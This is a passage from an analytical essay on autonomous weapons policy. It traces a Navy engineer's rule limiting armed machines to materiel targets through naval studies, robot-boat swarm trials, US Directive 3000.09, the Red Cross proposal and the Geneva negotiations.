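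A supervisor can correct a machine's mistake only if he has information the machine lacks and time to use it. The Patriot operator who fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide and nothing to go on but the system's label. Carlson, on the Sides, had his own view of the airliner and judged it correctly, but the decision to fire wasn't his. Giving a supervisor independent information therefore matters more than adding people to watch the same screen.

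A supervisor can also recognise that the equipment is unreliable, if somebody tells him. On the Gettysburg, a warning that IFF was faulty would have meant that the lack of a friendly reply was not evidence of an enemy. Designers could similarly prevent an automatic weapon from firing by itself whenever its identification system fails a test. But an enemy who disrupted IFF could then switch off the automatic defence.

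The Gettysburg fired its two missiles about a minute apart, so a prompt cease-fire order after the first might have spared the second jet's crew a very narrow escape.

People supervising a weapon cannot catch some errors. If the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile are too broad, the operator sees only the result, and the people who wrote and tested the criteria are the ones who could have found the mistake. Supervision during the attack cannot replace writing and testing the criteria well beforehand. For Patriot, that would have meant testing them against friendly aircraft with broken transponders.

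Air and naval defence also has a safeguard that a machine searching for mortars on land would lack. The aircraft most at risk belong to the same side as the weapon. They carry transponders and fly on agreed routes, and their crews can make contact by radio. A farmer towing a length of pipe has no transponder and no way to call the machine's operator.

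## How naval and defence research shaped the idea

Canning developed his rule in a Navy laboratory when the Navy was already funding several studies of uncrewed machines. Those early studies influenced which problems he tried to solve. The Navy's later trials show which parts of an attack it has been willing to automate.

### Two studies that said little about weapons

In 2000 the Coastal Systems Station, a Florida laboratory then part of the Dahlgren division, began studying how unmanned systems could support naval forces. Summey and colleagues reported in June 2001 that the Navy could use one framework to develop and operate these systems across its main missions. They thought standard, interchangeable parts would be the key to making the systems affordable.

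The Naval Research Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the Navy on science, began a second study in 2002. The Office of Naval Research's *Terms of Reference* required it to consider machines working alone or in swarms, and how autonomous they should be. The panel heard 38 briefings and visited seven commands. In *Roles of Unmanned Vehicles*, Bachkosky, Begley and colleagues (2003) called the combat potential of these machines "virtually unlimited". They counted more than 120 types of unmanned aircraft alone, but found that the Navy's programmes lacked coordination and that nobody had produced a formal quantitative analysis to justify the spending.

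The Navy had also asked which uses would save staff and money. The committee suggested some, but said it lacked the time and data to address affordability meaningfully. Its study therefore contained no figures to support Canning's 2006 argument that an operator for every armed machine would cost too much.

The panel's best-known finding was that there were "cultural and policy obstacles". Its summary cited examples such as people's reluctance to trust a machine with a human task and their fear that machines would replace them. Canning's 2005 report emphasised a different obstacle, the fear that an armed machine would go out of control. In the introduction, he wrote that both earlier studies had mentioned arming these machines without going into detail, and he set out to provide it. Grey Havoc, a forum contributor, reproduces the introduction in *a definitive work on factors impacting the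 arming of unmanned vehicles*.

The two studies therefore gave Canning a problem to work on, but the idea of attacking only weapons came later, from his talks with Navy lawyers. The 2003 report contains one hint of his moral argument. A slide on the opportunities for unmanned vehicles lists enemy casualties, along with friendly and civilian ones, as a cultural concern. The panel was at least aware that enemy deaths could matter some months before Dahlgren met with the lawyers in September 2003.

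### The Navy pays for a study of ethics

The Office of Naval Research, which funds much of the Navy's science, later paid three researchers at California Polytechnic State University to examine the ethics of military robots. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) asked how programmers could make a robot behave morally, whether robots could obey the laws of war, and who would be responsible if one caused unlawful harm. They also asked how much risk is acceptable and who should decide that.

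Lin and colleagues thought these questions were urgent because Congress wanted a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. Yet the Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 didn't contain the word "ethics". They wanted to guide the research responsibly and prevent a public backlash, not to delay the work. That suited their sponsor, which was developing such machines, although they also consulted two prominent critics, Sharkey and Sparrow.

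Their main recommendation was to aim for a robot that behaves better than human soldiers, especially by committing fewer war crimes, but not a perfect one. Engineers could try to make it follow the laws of war and its rules of engagement, or make it behave ethically only in the situations where commanders would use it. They favoured programming it with a mix of rules written in advance and learning from experience.

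The study's acknowledgements credit Canning with helpful discussions, but its standard comes from Arkin and doesn't forbid machines from attacking people. The opening pages describe hypothetical robots securing streets full of snipers and even serving as front-line infantry, jobs that a machine could not do by itself under Canning's rule. Following that rule could still be one way to meet the standard, since an army could restrict its robots to situations where they need to recognise only weapons.

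A year later, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, described an accident that makes such a restriction look less reassuring. In October 2007 a South African robotic cannon malfunctioned, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14. It was an anti-aircraft gun, intended to target objects rather than people, but a limit on what a gun may select doesn't protect people nearby if it fires out of control.

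Lin and colleagues also explained why learning machines are hard to predict. If designers knew exactly what a machine would learn, they could program it in from the start. Canning's machines would be hard to predict for the same reason when they learned about unfamiliar weapons.

Arkin's research on the "ethical governor", which might allow a robot to attack people lawfully, also had military funding, from the Army Research Office. At the same time, a Navy engineer was arguing for a rival approach, in which machines should attack only weapons.

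The clearest naval support for the materiel-only rule came from *Brave New Warfare* (Larkin, 2011), a master's thesis by a Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School. Larkin concluded that lethal autonomy works best when "limited to the targeting of an enemy's weapons systems and aircraft". He expected it to be more useful in conventional wars than against insurgents.

Larkin's version was narrower than Canning's because he also wanted "highly scripted environments", where commanders can plan closely for what the machine will meet. His agreement with Canning is not fully independent evidence, because both Canning and George Lucas, one of Larkin's two advisers, had taken part in discussions for the 2008 study. Larkin's thesis also expresses his own views, not the Navy's.

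### How far Dahlgren influenced the 2012 directive

The Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Canning has claimed that Dahlgren's work helped force the Pentagon to write it, and that the directive mirrors Dahlgren's approach. He sat on the working group, so he knew how the policy developed, but he also had an interest in claiming credit for his laboratory.

Naval staff could plausibly have influenced a Pentagon-wide policy, because they had done so before. *Status Update* (Kratovil, 2006), a presentation from the Navy's weapons-safety office, describes how the coordinator of the military's joint robotics programme asked the Navy in fiscal year 2005 to write common safety guidance for robots. The Office of the Secretary of Defense then extended the work to all unmanned systems. The ethics study's thanks to Canning show that his ideas were also circulating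 outside Dahlgren by 2012.

The directive does resemble his proposal in one respect. It exempts certain supervised defences from extra senior review only if they don't select people as targets. But its drafters could have arrived at that condition without him. They needed a policy that let the Navy keep using Phalanx and Aegis, which shoot at missiles and aircraft. An exemption written for those systems would naturally be limited to defences that target objects rather than people.

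The directive is also narrower than Canning's rule in one respect and more permissive in another. Its exemption covers local defence, whereas Canning wanted machines to go out and search for weapons. If the drafters were copying Dahlgren's approach, they left out its central prohibition, because the directive lets senior officials approve a machine that selects people by itself, which Canning would never have allowed.

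Canning's claim that Dahlgren contributed is therefore credible, but the claim that it forced the policy needs better evidence, such as minutes of the working group or testimony from another member. Scharre, who led the group, would be an especially useful witness because he had no stake in Dahlgren's reputation.

### What the robot boats decided for themselves

The Navy's best-known trials of autonomous swarms began with small boats. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, their original purpose was to prevent another attack like the one on the destroyer USS Cole in 2000. Two suicide bombers had rammed a boat full of explosives into the ship while it was refuelling in Yemen, killing 17 sailors.

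That threat is difficult for a machine that recognises weapons, because a bomber's boat may look just like a fishing boat until it turns towards the ship. The machine would have to assess the boat's behaviour as well as recognise its shape.

The boats' vision software came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had built rovers that could avoid rocks on Mars without waiting for instructions from Earth. By 2009 the naval system used six cameras in a weatherproof case around a mast. A computer compared their images with a library of sea scenes and ships. Later software combined what all the boats detected into one shared picture, which each boat used to work out where to go.

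In August 2014 the Office of Naval Research tested robot boats on the James River in Virginia. *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* (Tucker, 2014) describes 13 of them escorting a large ship. Together they carried loudspeakers, flashing lights, a .50-calibre machine gun and a microwave heat ray. When a helicopter crew spotted a suspicious boat, the robots had to keep it away from the ship.

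The equipment resembles the warning, heat beam and gun that Canning wanted on his own machine. But armed forces often plan to use force in stages, so the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced the design.

Accounts differ on how much the boats did alone. The Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014) announced that unmanned boats could for the first time "swarm" offensively on hostile vessels. The Center for Public Integrity says five boats swarmed others they "deemed hostile", but in Tucker's account people noticed the suspect first. According to a Navy caption in Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats* (2014), the boats ran "autonomously or by remote control", so operators may have steered some of them part of the time.

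By late 2016 the boats could identify a possible enemy vessel with less human help, then surround and harass it. In a trial on the lower Chesapeake Bay, they patrolled "with only remote human supervision", according to the Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016). The headline of Defense One's *The US Navy’s Autonomous Swarm Boats Can Now Decide What to Attack* (2016) overstates what they could do, because following a boat is much less serious than shooting at it and easier to undo after a mistake.

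A Pentagon office that speeds up new technology had meanwhile begun looking for offensive uses. One result was Sea Mob, a Marine Corps programme that ran about half a dozen uncrewed 35-foot inflatable boats off Wallops Island, Virginia, in October 2018. The boats moved into positions from which machine guns on their bows could, in theory, protect troops landing on a beach. A source told the Center for Public Integrity that the software was progressing from identifying ships to classifying them as friendly or threatening based on their behaviour.

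Troops landing on a beach may need protection from enemy soldiers as well as from enemy boats and gun positions. Canning's rule would require an operator for shots at the soldiers, and the boats protecting the troops would have to distinguish soldiers from the other targets.

The Navy launched Sea Hunter, a much larger vessel at 132 feet long, in 2016 and hoped it would one day hunt submarines. It sailed 2,500 miles between Hawaii and California on its own, but carried no weapons. Sinking a submarine would satisfy Canning's rule but, as with the CAPTOR mine, would not spare the crew.

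Dahlgren, Canning's own laboratory, ran its own trial in September 2014. DefenceTalk's *Navy Integrates Weapon Systems with Unmanned Vehicles for New Surface Warfare Capability* (2014) reports that uncrewed boats and aircraft sent targeting data to operators, who engaged imaginary threats with live gunfire on the Potomac River. The trial used the machines as spotters and left the engagement to people. Canning later moved to less controversial work. By 2017 he had retired from Dahlgren, and NAVSEA, the Navy command that oversees it, reported that his company was developing an uncrewed system to detect explosives and drugs.

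The table compares the five projects.

| Project | What the machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| James River, August 2014 | Escorted a ship and swarmed a suspect boat | Spotted the suspect from a helicopter |
| Dahlgren, September 2014 | Sent targeting data | Engaged the targets |
| Chesapeake Bay, 2016 | Patrolled, identified a possible enemy and followed it | Supervised from a distance |
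| Sea Mob, October 2018 | Moved into firing positions | Kept the decision to use lethal force |
| Sea Hunter, by 2019 | Crossed 2,500 miles of ocean | Had not yet decided how to arm it |

Between 2014 and 2018, the machines took over more of the detecting, tracking and identifying, while people still decided whether to fire. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2019 that designers of new weapons still required human approval for lethal force, but that removing this requirement would take only minor modifications. The trials developed most of what Canning's machine would need, but did not test his central idea that a machine could safely make the final decision if its targets were weapons.

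Rear Admiral David Hahn, who then ran the Office of Naval Research, thought the step to more capable machines was smaller than critics suggested. He pointed to the Navy's long experience with automatic systems and said of the newer ones that "the fundamentals are the same". The Navy has trusted machines to fire for decades. But Phalanx detects objects that move like a missile, while an autonomous patrol boat must work out what another boat's crew intends, and the Navy's experience with Phalanx is little evidence of how well a machine can do that.

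### Later studies put speed first

The Naval Research Advisory Committee returned to the subject in 2017 and was much more impatient than its predecessors. Its report, *Autonomous and Unmanned Systems in the Department of the Navy*, warned that the Navy must "leverage autonomy faster or lose the next war". The panel expected machines to move from having a person "on the loop" to having one "out of the loop", a term it used for systems that learn and make decisions without human intervention.

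On safety, the panel described the most advanced learning software as effectively a "black box", said that many established ways of checking aircraft software wouldn't work for it, and called for a much larger research programme on testing. It also wanted restrictions on early use to match the risk, so that a cheap machine would face fewer obstacles than an expensive one. That approach makes sense if the main danger is losing the machine, but price is a poor guide to the risk from an armed drone, because a cheap one can kill a bystander as easily as an expensive one.

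One of the panel's examples was software to help Marines in a vehicle watch for threats. The panel illustrated the training data with pictures of children, refugees and "men with guns". The software would only alert the Marines, who would decide what to do, but it would have to sort people into categories. Canning, by contrast, had restricted his machines to attacking weapons so that they would not have to do this.

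An image-recognition system that was 94% accurate impressed the panel. If the Marines' software wrongly flagged 6% of harmless people, it would raise 30 false alarms in a crowd of 500, though accuracy on photographs doesn't translate directly into a rate of false alarms on a street.

Naval planning documents from 2021 also put military capability first. In his foreword to the U.S. Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework*, Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the Navy, called for "affordable, lethal, scalable, and connected capabilities". American officers often use "lethal" to mean effective in combat, so the word needn't imply an intent to target people. Still, the Navy kept Canning's argument about affordability but not his hope that robots would make war less lethal.

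CNA, a research centre that works for the Navy, also expected increasingly autonomous weapons to bring a "major technological revolution" in warfare (CNA, 2017). In December 2021 it published *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, which tried to turn ethical principles into requirements that engineers could meet. The study sorted the risks of delegating a decision to a machine into categories, including whether there are people or objects nearby that the machine must avoid, and how long and over how large an area it will operate.

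This approach is more flexible than Canning's and probably more useful to an engineer. His rule depends on what the target is and leaves the commander to consider the surroundings. With a list like CNA's, an official would judge an unattended gun in a desert very differently from the same gun beside a school. But a list of risks doesn't set out which ones are unacceptable, so an official could work through it and still approve a machine that attacks people. Canning's rule is at least clear on that point.

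### The drone organisations of 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon began to put its scattered drone programmes under common leadership. On 29 June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The memo created an office to oversee the development, purchase and fielding of most unmanned systems, with exceptions for some large existing programmes.

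The office's director sets safety certification standards, oversees operational testing and can stop the military from fielding a system. But the memo emphasizes speed and scale. It says that adversaries produce millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States has been slow to catch up. It doesn't restrict autonomous weapons to materiel targets.

That omission is only weak evidence that the Pentagon has rejected the idea, because the memo deals with buying and managing equipment, and an organisational order would be unlikely to contain a targeting rule. Part of the office's work also fits the materiel-only rule well, since its portfolio includes defences against enemy drones, which have nobody aboard.

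Hegseth went further on 30 September and proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners want the command operating by 1 October 2027 and intend to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. The new command needs authority from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the planners say, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

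The command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and deliver "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange means making the enemy spend more than you do, as Ukraine does when it destroys a Shahed with a cheaper interceptor. The planners named their effort Project Agincourt after the battle of 1415, in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in expensive armour.

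Canning would have recognised the mission statement's concern with cost and numbers, but the statement includes neither his limit on targets nor his hope of sparing the enemy. A commander could adopt the materiel-only rule without contradicting the statement, but could also send autonomous weapons against people if the directive allowed it.

The new portfolio office may have some influence over that policy. In his June memo, Hegseth left the Pentagon's policy office in charge but told it to coordinate all policy on unmanned systems with the portfolio's director, whose main job is to get more of them into service quickly.

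## Where law and policy draw the line between things and people

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth's new portfolio office may help to shape, separates objects from people, as Canning did, but only to decide how much scrutiny a weapon gets. A machine that selects people by itself must undergo a review by some of the department's most senior officials, while some weapons that attack only objects are exempt.

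The directive's current text may not last long. President Trump ordered an update in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It was due by 3 September, and CSIS notes that the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it, as it did with a new targeting doctrine in April, but the 2023 text is still the latest public one.

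### Which weapons skip the senior review

The table compares the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's exemptions from senior review. "Non-kinetic" force, such as radio jamming, works without physical impact.

| Use of the weapon | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging only targets that an operator has selected | Exempt | Exempt if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
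| Supervised local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against urgent or saturation attacks | Exempt unless it selects humans as targets | Exempt if the targets are materiel |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt if the targets are materiel |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt | Exempt |
| Any other autonomous use | Senior review | Senior review |

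The first row applies to any kind of target. An operator who picks out a group of soldiers can send a homing weapon after them, and the weapon needs no senior review because a person selected the target. Canning would not have objected, since he wanted people to decide whether to attack other people.

For weapons of this kind on uncrewed platforms, the 2012 version also required that a weapon not start selecting new targets if it lost contact with its operator, for example because of jamming. The 2023 version drops that requirement. A drone built to choose its own targets once jammed would still need the senior review because it would have an autonomous mode.

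The second row covers guns like Phalanx. In 2012 the condition was that the weapon must not select humans, and in 2023 it changed to requiring that the targets be materiel. The two conditions usually allow the same targets. A fishing boat packed with explosives is an exception, or may be one. It met the 2012 condition because it is not a human, but it is less clearly "materiel". The directive takes that word from the US military's dictionary, which defines it as the items that equip and support military activities. Under either wording, an object still counts as one when it has a crew.

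The 2023 version also allows "networked defense", in which the weapon is away from the ship or base it protects. This makes sense for a destroyer covering a supply ship. But the person supervising the weapon may now be far from it, and can stop it only while the link between them works.

### Killing people to protect a machine

The third row is new, and its justification is weaker. Phalanx saves the sailors on board when it stops a missile, but a gun on an uncrewed boat protects only equipment. The exemption covers that gun whether the attacker is a drone or a crewed patrol boat. If it is a drone, nobody has to die on either side, but if it is a patrol boat with six people in it, the gun may kill them to save a machine.

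This exemption is also worded more loosely than the one for crewed ships, which the Department of Defense limits to "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks". For uncrewed vehicles, the weapon need only be "defending" them while they are deployed. A commander could argue that destroying a missile launcher on the coast defends a robot boat sailing within its range. That would be a strained reading of an exemption meant for self-protection, but the clause doesn't exclude it. If the Pentagon accepted that reading, a supervised machine could hunt launchers much as Canning wanted, without any senior review.

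The last exemption doesn't require anyone to supervise the weapon, and it isn't limited to defence. Under it, an uncrewed aircraft could search for enemy radars and jam them by itself. The exemption comes close to the narrower version of Canning's rule, under which a machine could attack weapons by itself only where it wasn't expected to kill anyone. But it would not cover all of Canning's design, because the heat beam he suggested is non-lethal force against people. A machine that chose to use the beam by itself would need the senior review.

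### What an exemption leaves in place

An exempt weapon still has to go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. It needs a legal review and realistic testing, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies, once before formal development and again before fielding.

The exemption also depends on how forces use the weapon. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify it for anything outside the exempt uses. Without that approval, a captain who set his ship's defensive gun to search a coastline for launchers would break the policy, even if every launcher were a lawful target.

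The ordinary review process is getting faster for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials can issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk.

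The case for quick approval is strongest for these weapons, because most of their targets have nobody aboard. The remaining danger is to people near the target. On USS Iwo Jima, for example, a Phalanx gun firing at the wreckage of a drone killed an officer. What reviewers count as a material change will therefore matter a great deal. Moving a gun from a desert base to one beside a town ought to qualify, even though the gun and the drones are the same.

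### What the senior reviewers check

A weapon that isn't exempt needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in this group.

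At the first stage, they check several things about the design:

- whether it lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement
- whether it will finish its attacks within the time and area they intended, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions
- whether it takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets
- whether it limits the likelihood and the consequences of failures
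- whether there are adequate plans for testing it, and for applying the department's principles on AI
- whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review

None of these checks forbids a weapon that selects people as targets. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). The three officials could approve a machine that finds and shoots soldiers by itself if they were satisfied on the other points and the lawyers agreed, and they could reject one that attacks only empty launchers.

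The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The 2012 version of the policy expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version omits that exclusion, but another part still requires the military services to have every autonomous weapon reviewed for legality, so the practical difference may be small.

People who follow the policy disagreed about how much the 2023 revision changed. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to help bring these weapons into the arsenal. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, presented it as the first major update since the original policy, which he had helped write.

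Klare can point to the new exemption for uncrewed vehicles. He could also point to the softer wording on testing, which was meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected in 2012 but only to give "sufficient confidence" that they would in 2023. But the revision also added requirements. The 2012 reviewers had to check only that a weapon would finish its attacks in the intended time, while the 2023 reviewers must also consider the area and the risk to non-targets, which is sensible for a machine that searches for its targets.

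The directive's 2023 revision also requires tests of whether the AI is robust and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it to correct unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't set out exactly how to run those tests. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI, which is therefore only partly right.

The directive also doesn't give an acceptable error rate. It counts decoys, jamming and software errors among the causes of failure, and requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target, which is reasonable because a weapon that never fires can't protect anyone. The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing the work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. For a machine that searches farmland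 for mortars, those thresholds would matter more than the list of permitted targets, because almost everything it examined would be harmless.

### "May require" and "always in the loop"

The doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 covers joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News saw the unpublished text, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

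"May require" is a forecast and doesn't authorise autonomous weapons, which would still need approval under the directive. The forecast relies on the argument from speed, but the sentence isn't limited to missiles or other threats that arrive too fast for a person to respond. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, though it doesn't supply them. An appendix adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law.

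A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". A defence official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The last claim misdescribes the directive, which even exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. A sailor watching Phalanx in its automatic mode is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The first two claims are easier to defend, because switching on the gun could count as the critical decision and the department may not regard the gun's older software as AI. But if switching on a weapon counts, a human would also be "always in the loop" when a commander sends out a machine to hunt tanks for a day.

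The doctrine also has new material on reducing harm to civilians. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS describes a mistaken American strike on an Iranian girls' school, apparently the same one. Reportedly outdated data had labelled the school a military facility. A rule against targeting people would not have prevented the strike, because the data identified the target as a building.

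The AI company Anthropic, whose software the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the department over a different limit. Anthropic maintained that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that people should make the final decision to use force. That condition applies whether the target is a person or a weapon. Canning would have accepted it only for attacks on people.

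### What Congress might add

Congress could put some of this policy into law, which a defence secretary can't rewrite. According to NOTUS, the Senate's annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive, but doesn't explain what that judgement would involve. The bill would also turn some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House bill is less detailed and instructs the Pentagon to update the directive, taking many of the same issues into account.

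Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, gave NOTUS a reason to go further when he said that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so "easier for you to go to war". This is close to Sparrow's objection. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, worried that any policy might be out of date within six months. Horowitz was less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully protect the human role in decisions to use force.

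The bills may not become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from 17 November, reports that the House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate failed to open debate on its version and had not returned to it. Negotiators were working on a compromise, but both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed a final text. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again.

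### The Red Cross would ban machines that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross draws a firmer line, and since 2021 has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. It would also prohibit any autonomous weapon, whatever its target, whose effects its users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A machine that learned new targets in the field and passed them on to others, as Canning hoped his would, could fall under the second prohibition even if it never aimed at a person.

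For the remaining weapons, the Red Cross proposes a combination of limits:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles or warships.
- **Time and place:** limits on how long the weapon operates, over how large an area and on what scale, so that a person can still judge the particular attack.
- **Surroundings:** use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
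- **Supervision:** a person who can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

The limit on targets is stricter than Canning's rule in some ways. It excludes a civilian lorry that the enemy uses to carry rockets, because the lorry is a military objective only through its use. It also seems to exclude a converted pleasure boat full of explosives. This is awkward for a navy that faces such boats, because a person would have to approve an attack on one even if it was approaching fast.

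The other limits deal with problems that a rule about targets leaves open. A machine searching empty desert for launchers for two hours would probably satisfy them, but it would not if it searched farmland for the same launchers for a week.

The Red Cross's proposal is weakest when the target has a crew. The Red Cross wants to keep machines from applying force to people, but a missile that destroys an occupied tank does exactly that. Since tanks are military by nature, the most natural reading of the proposal permits the attack and treats the tank as the target. This reading brings back Canning's distinction between aiming at a man and aiming at what he is sitting in, and the objections to it.

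### An older treaty with the same distinction

States have drawn a line between equipment and people for lasers as well as landmines. A 1995 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't cover blinding that happens as a side effect of lawful laser use, including use against optical equipment such as a tank's gunsight.

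This is a better precedent for Canning than his five weapons, because the states that wrote it deliberately treated equipment and people differently. But it has the same weakness that critics found in his rule. A gunner looking through the sight may still lose his eyesight, and his protection depends on what the weapon's makers designed it to do.

### The Geneva talks

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the same convention. A group of government experts decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. It added that, where necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. It did not prohibit machines from targeting people. A limit on the types of target could restrict a weapon to objects,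 but it could equally allow attacks on enemy soldiers in a defined area.

In September 2026 the group agreed on elements for a future instrument. Because the group decides by consensus, the text could have included a ban on targeting people only if the United States and Russia had agreed, and neither had supported such a ban in earlier rounds.

The convention's Review Conference closed on 21 November 2026. It mandated work on an instrument by 2028 but left open whether that instrument would be legally binding. A binding protocol would create obligations for the states that joined it, while a political declaration with the same wording would not. In 2023, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had jointly called for a treaty by 2026, so a treaty completed in 2028 would come two years after the date they set.

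The main positions were already well established before the conference:

- **The United States** has resisted a new treaty and prefers to spell out how existing law applies. In 2023 it and several allies proposed draft articles that would rule out weapons designed to target civilians, but not weapons that select enemy soldiers.
- **Russia** also considers existing law sufficient, and has opposed moving the subject out of Geneva. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for a resolution to hold further consultations in New York, and Russia was one of the three.
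- **Supporters of a treaty**, who include Austria, Mexico and more than a hundred other states, mostly favour a binding text in two parts. One part would ban some autonomous weapons, and the other would regulate the rest.
- **Campaigners** such as the Stop Killer Robots coalition want the ban to cover machines that target people and machines that operate without meaningful human control. They have long complained that the consensus rule gives the states developing these weapons a veto.

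The Congressional Research Service notes that the number of states and organisations calling for regulation or a ban is growing. Their number matters less for a treaty than it would in the General Assembly, because states that object could stay out, as the United States did with the ban on anti-personnel mines. But a treaty that included the United States and Russia would probably have to allow most of what they already plan to do.

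A rule that restricted only autonomous attacks on people might be the easiest to negotiate, because navies could keep Phalanx, and Ukraine and others could build automatic defences against drones. But the United States would have to give up the option, which its own directive leaves open, of approving machines that select soldiers as targets. Officials who expect future wars to "require" complete autonomy have a reason to keep that option.

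### A missile, a launcher and a tank

The table applies these texts to three targets. The first is a missile approaching a crewed warship, where a sailor is supervising the ship's automatic gun. For the other two, a commander has sent an armed machine to search enemy territory by itself. It finds a rocket launcher with nobody aboard, then a tank with its crew inside.

| Text | Incoming missile | Uncrewed launcher | Crewed tank |
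|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | Exempt from senior review | Senior review | Senior review |
| US directive, 2023 | Exempt from senior review | Senior review | Senior review |
| Red Cross proposal | Permitted within its limits | Permitted within its limits, away from civilians | Probably the same as the launcher |
| UN expert group, 2023 | Permitted if lawful, with limits where necessary | The same | The same |

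The table omits the April doctrine because the passages Bloomberg published contain no separate rule for any kind of target. The doctrine's forecast of completely autonomous systems could apply to all three kinds.

Everyone accepts autonomous attacks on missiles, but they disagree about attacks on launchers. American policy is in one respect stricter than the Red Cross proposal. Searching for launchers isn't local defence, so senior officials must approve the weapon twice, even for use in an empty desert. Once they have approved it, however, the American directive doesn't confine it to places without civilians, as the Red Cross proposal would. Commanders would have to rely on the ordinary law of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and on any conditions the reviewers attached.

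The Red Cross and the Pentagon would disagree much more sharply if the machine found a soldier on foot instead of the empty launcher. The Red Cross would forbid the machine to attack him, while the Pentagon would put a weapon designed to attack soldiers through the same review as one designed to destroy the launcher.

No text in the table gives the tank's crew more protection than the uncrewed launcher. The law on surrender still covers the crew, but a machine that recognises only tanks couldn't apply it. The negotiators working towards 2028 could require a person to approve any attack on a vehicle that may have people inside. An operator would then have to approve nearly every attack on a tank, since few tanks are visibly empty.

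## Whether machines fighting weapons would be a new kind of war

Canning described disarming an enemy instead of killing him as a new paradigm of warfare. Other writers have used that phrase or similar ones for faster wars, forces made up of cheap drones, and an era of war run by artificial intelligence. People often make these claims together, but evidence for one may not support another.

### Four different claims

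Unlike Canning's claim, which is about the purpose of an attack, "hyperwar" is a claim about tempo. In a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and the entrepreneur Amir Husain define it as conflict in which humans make almost none of the decisions in the "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. People give broad instructions, and machines make thousands of decisions without further human approval. Allen and Husain call this "a new paradigm for which we need to plan". Husain founded and led an AI company, so he had a commercial interest in the prediction.

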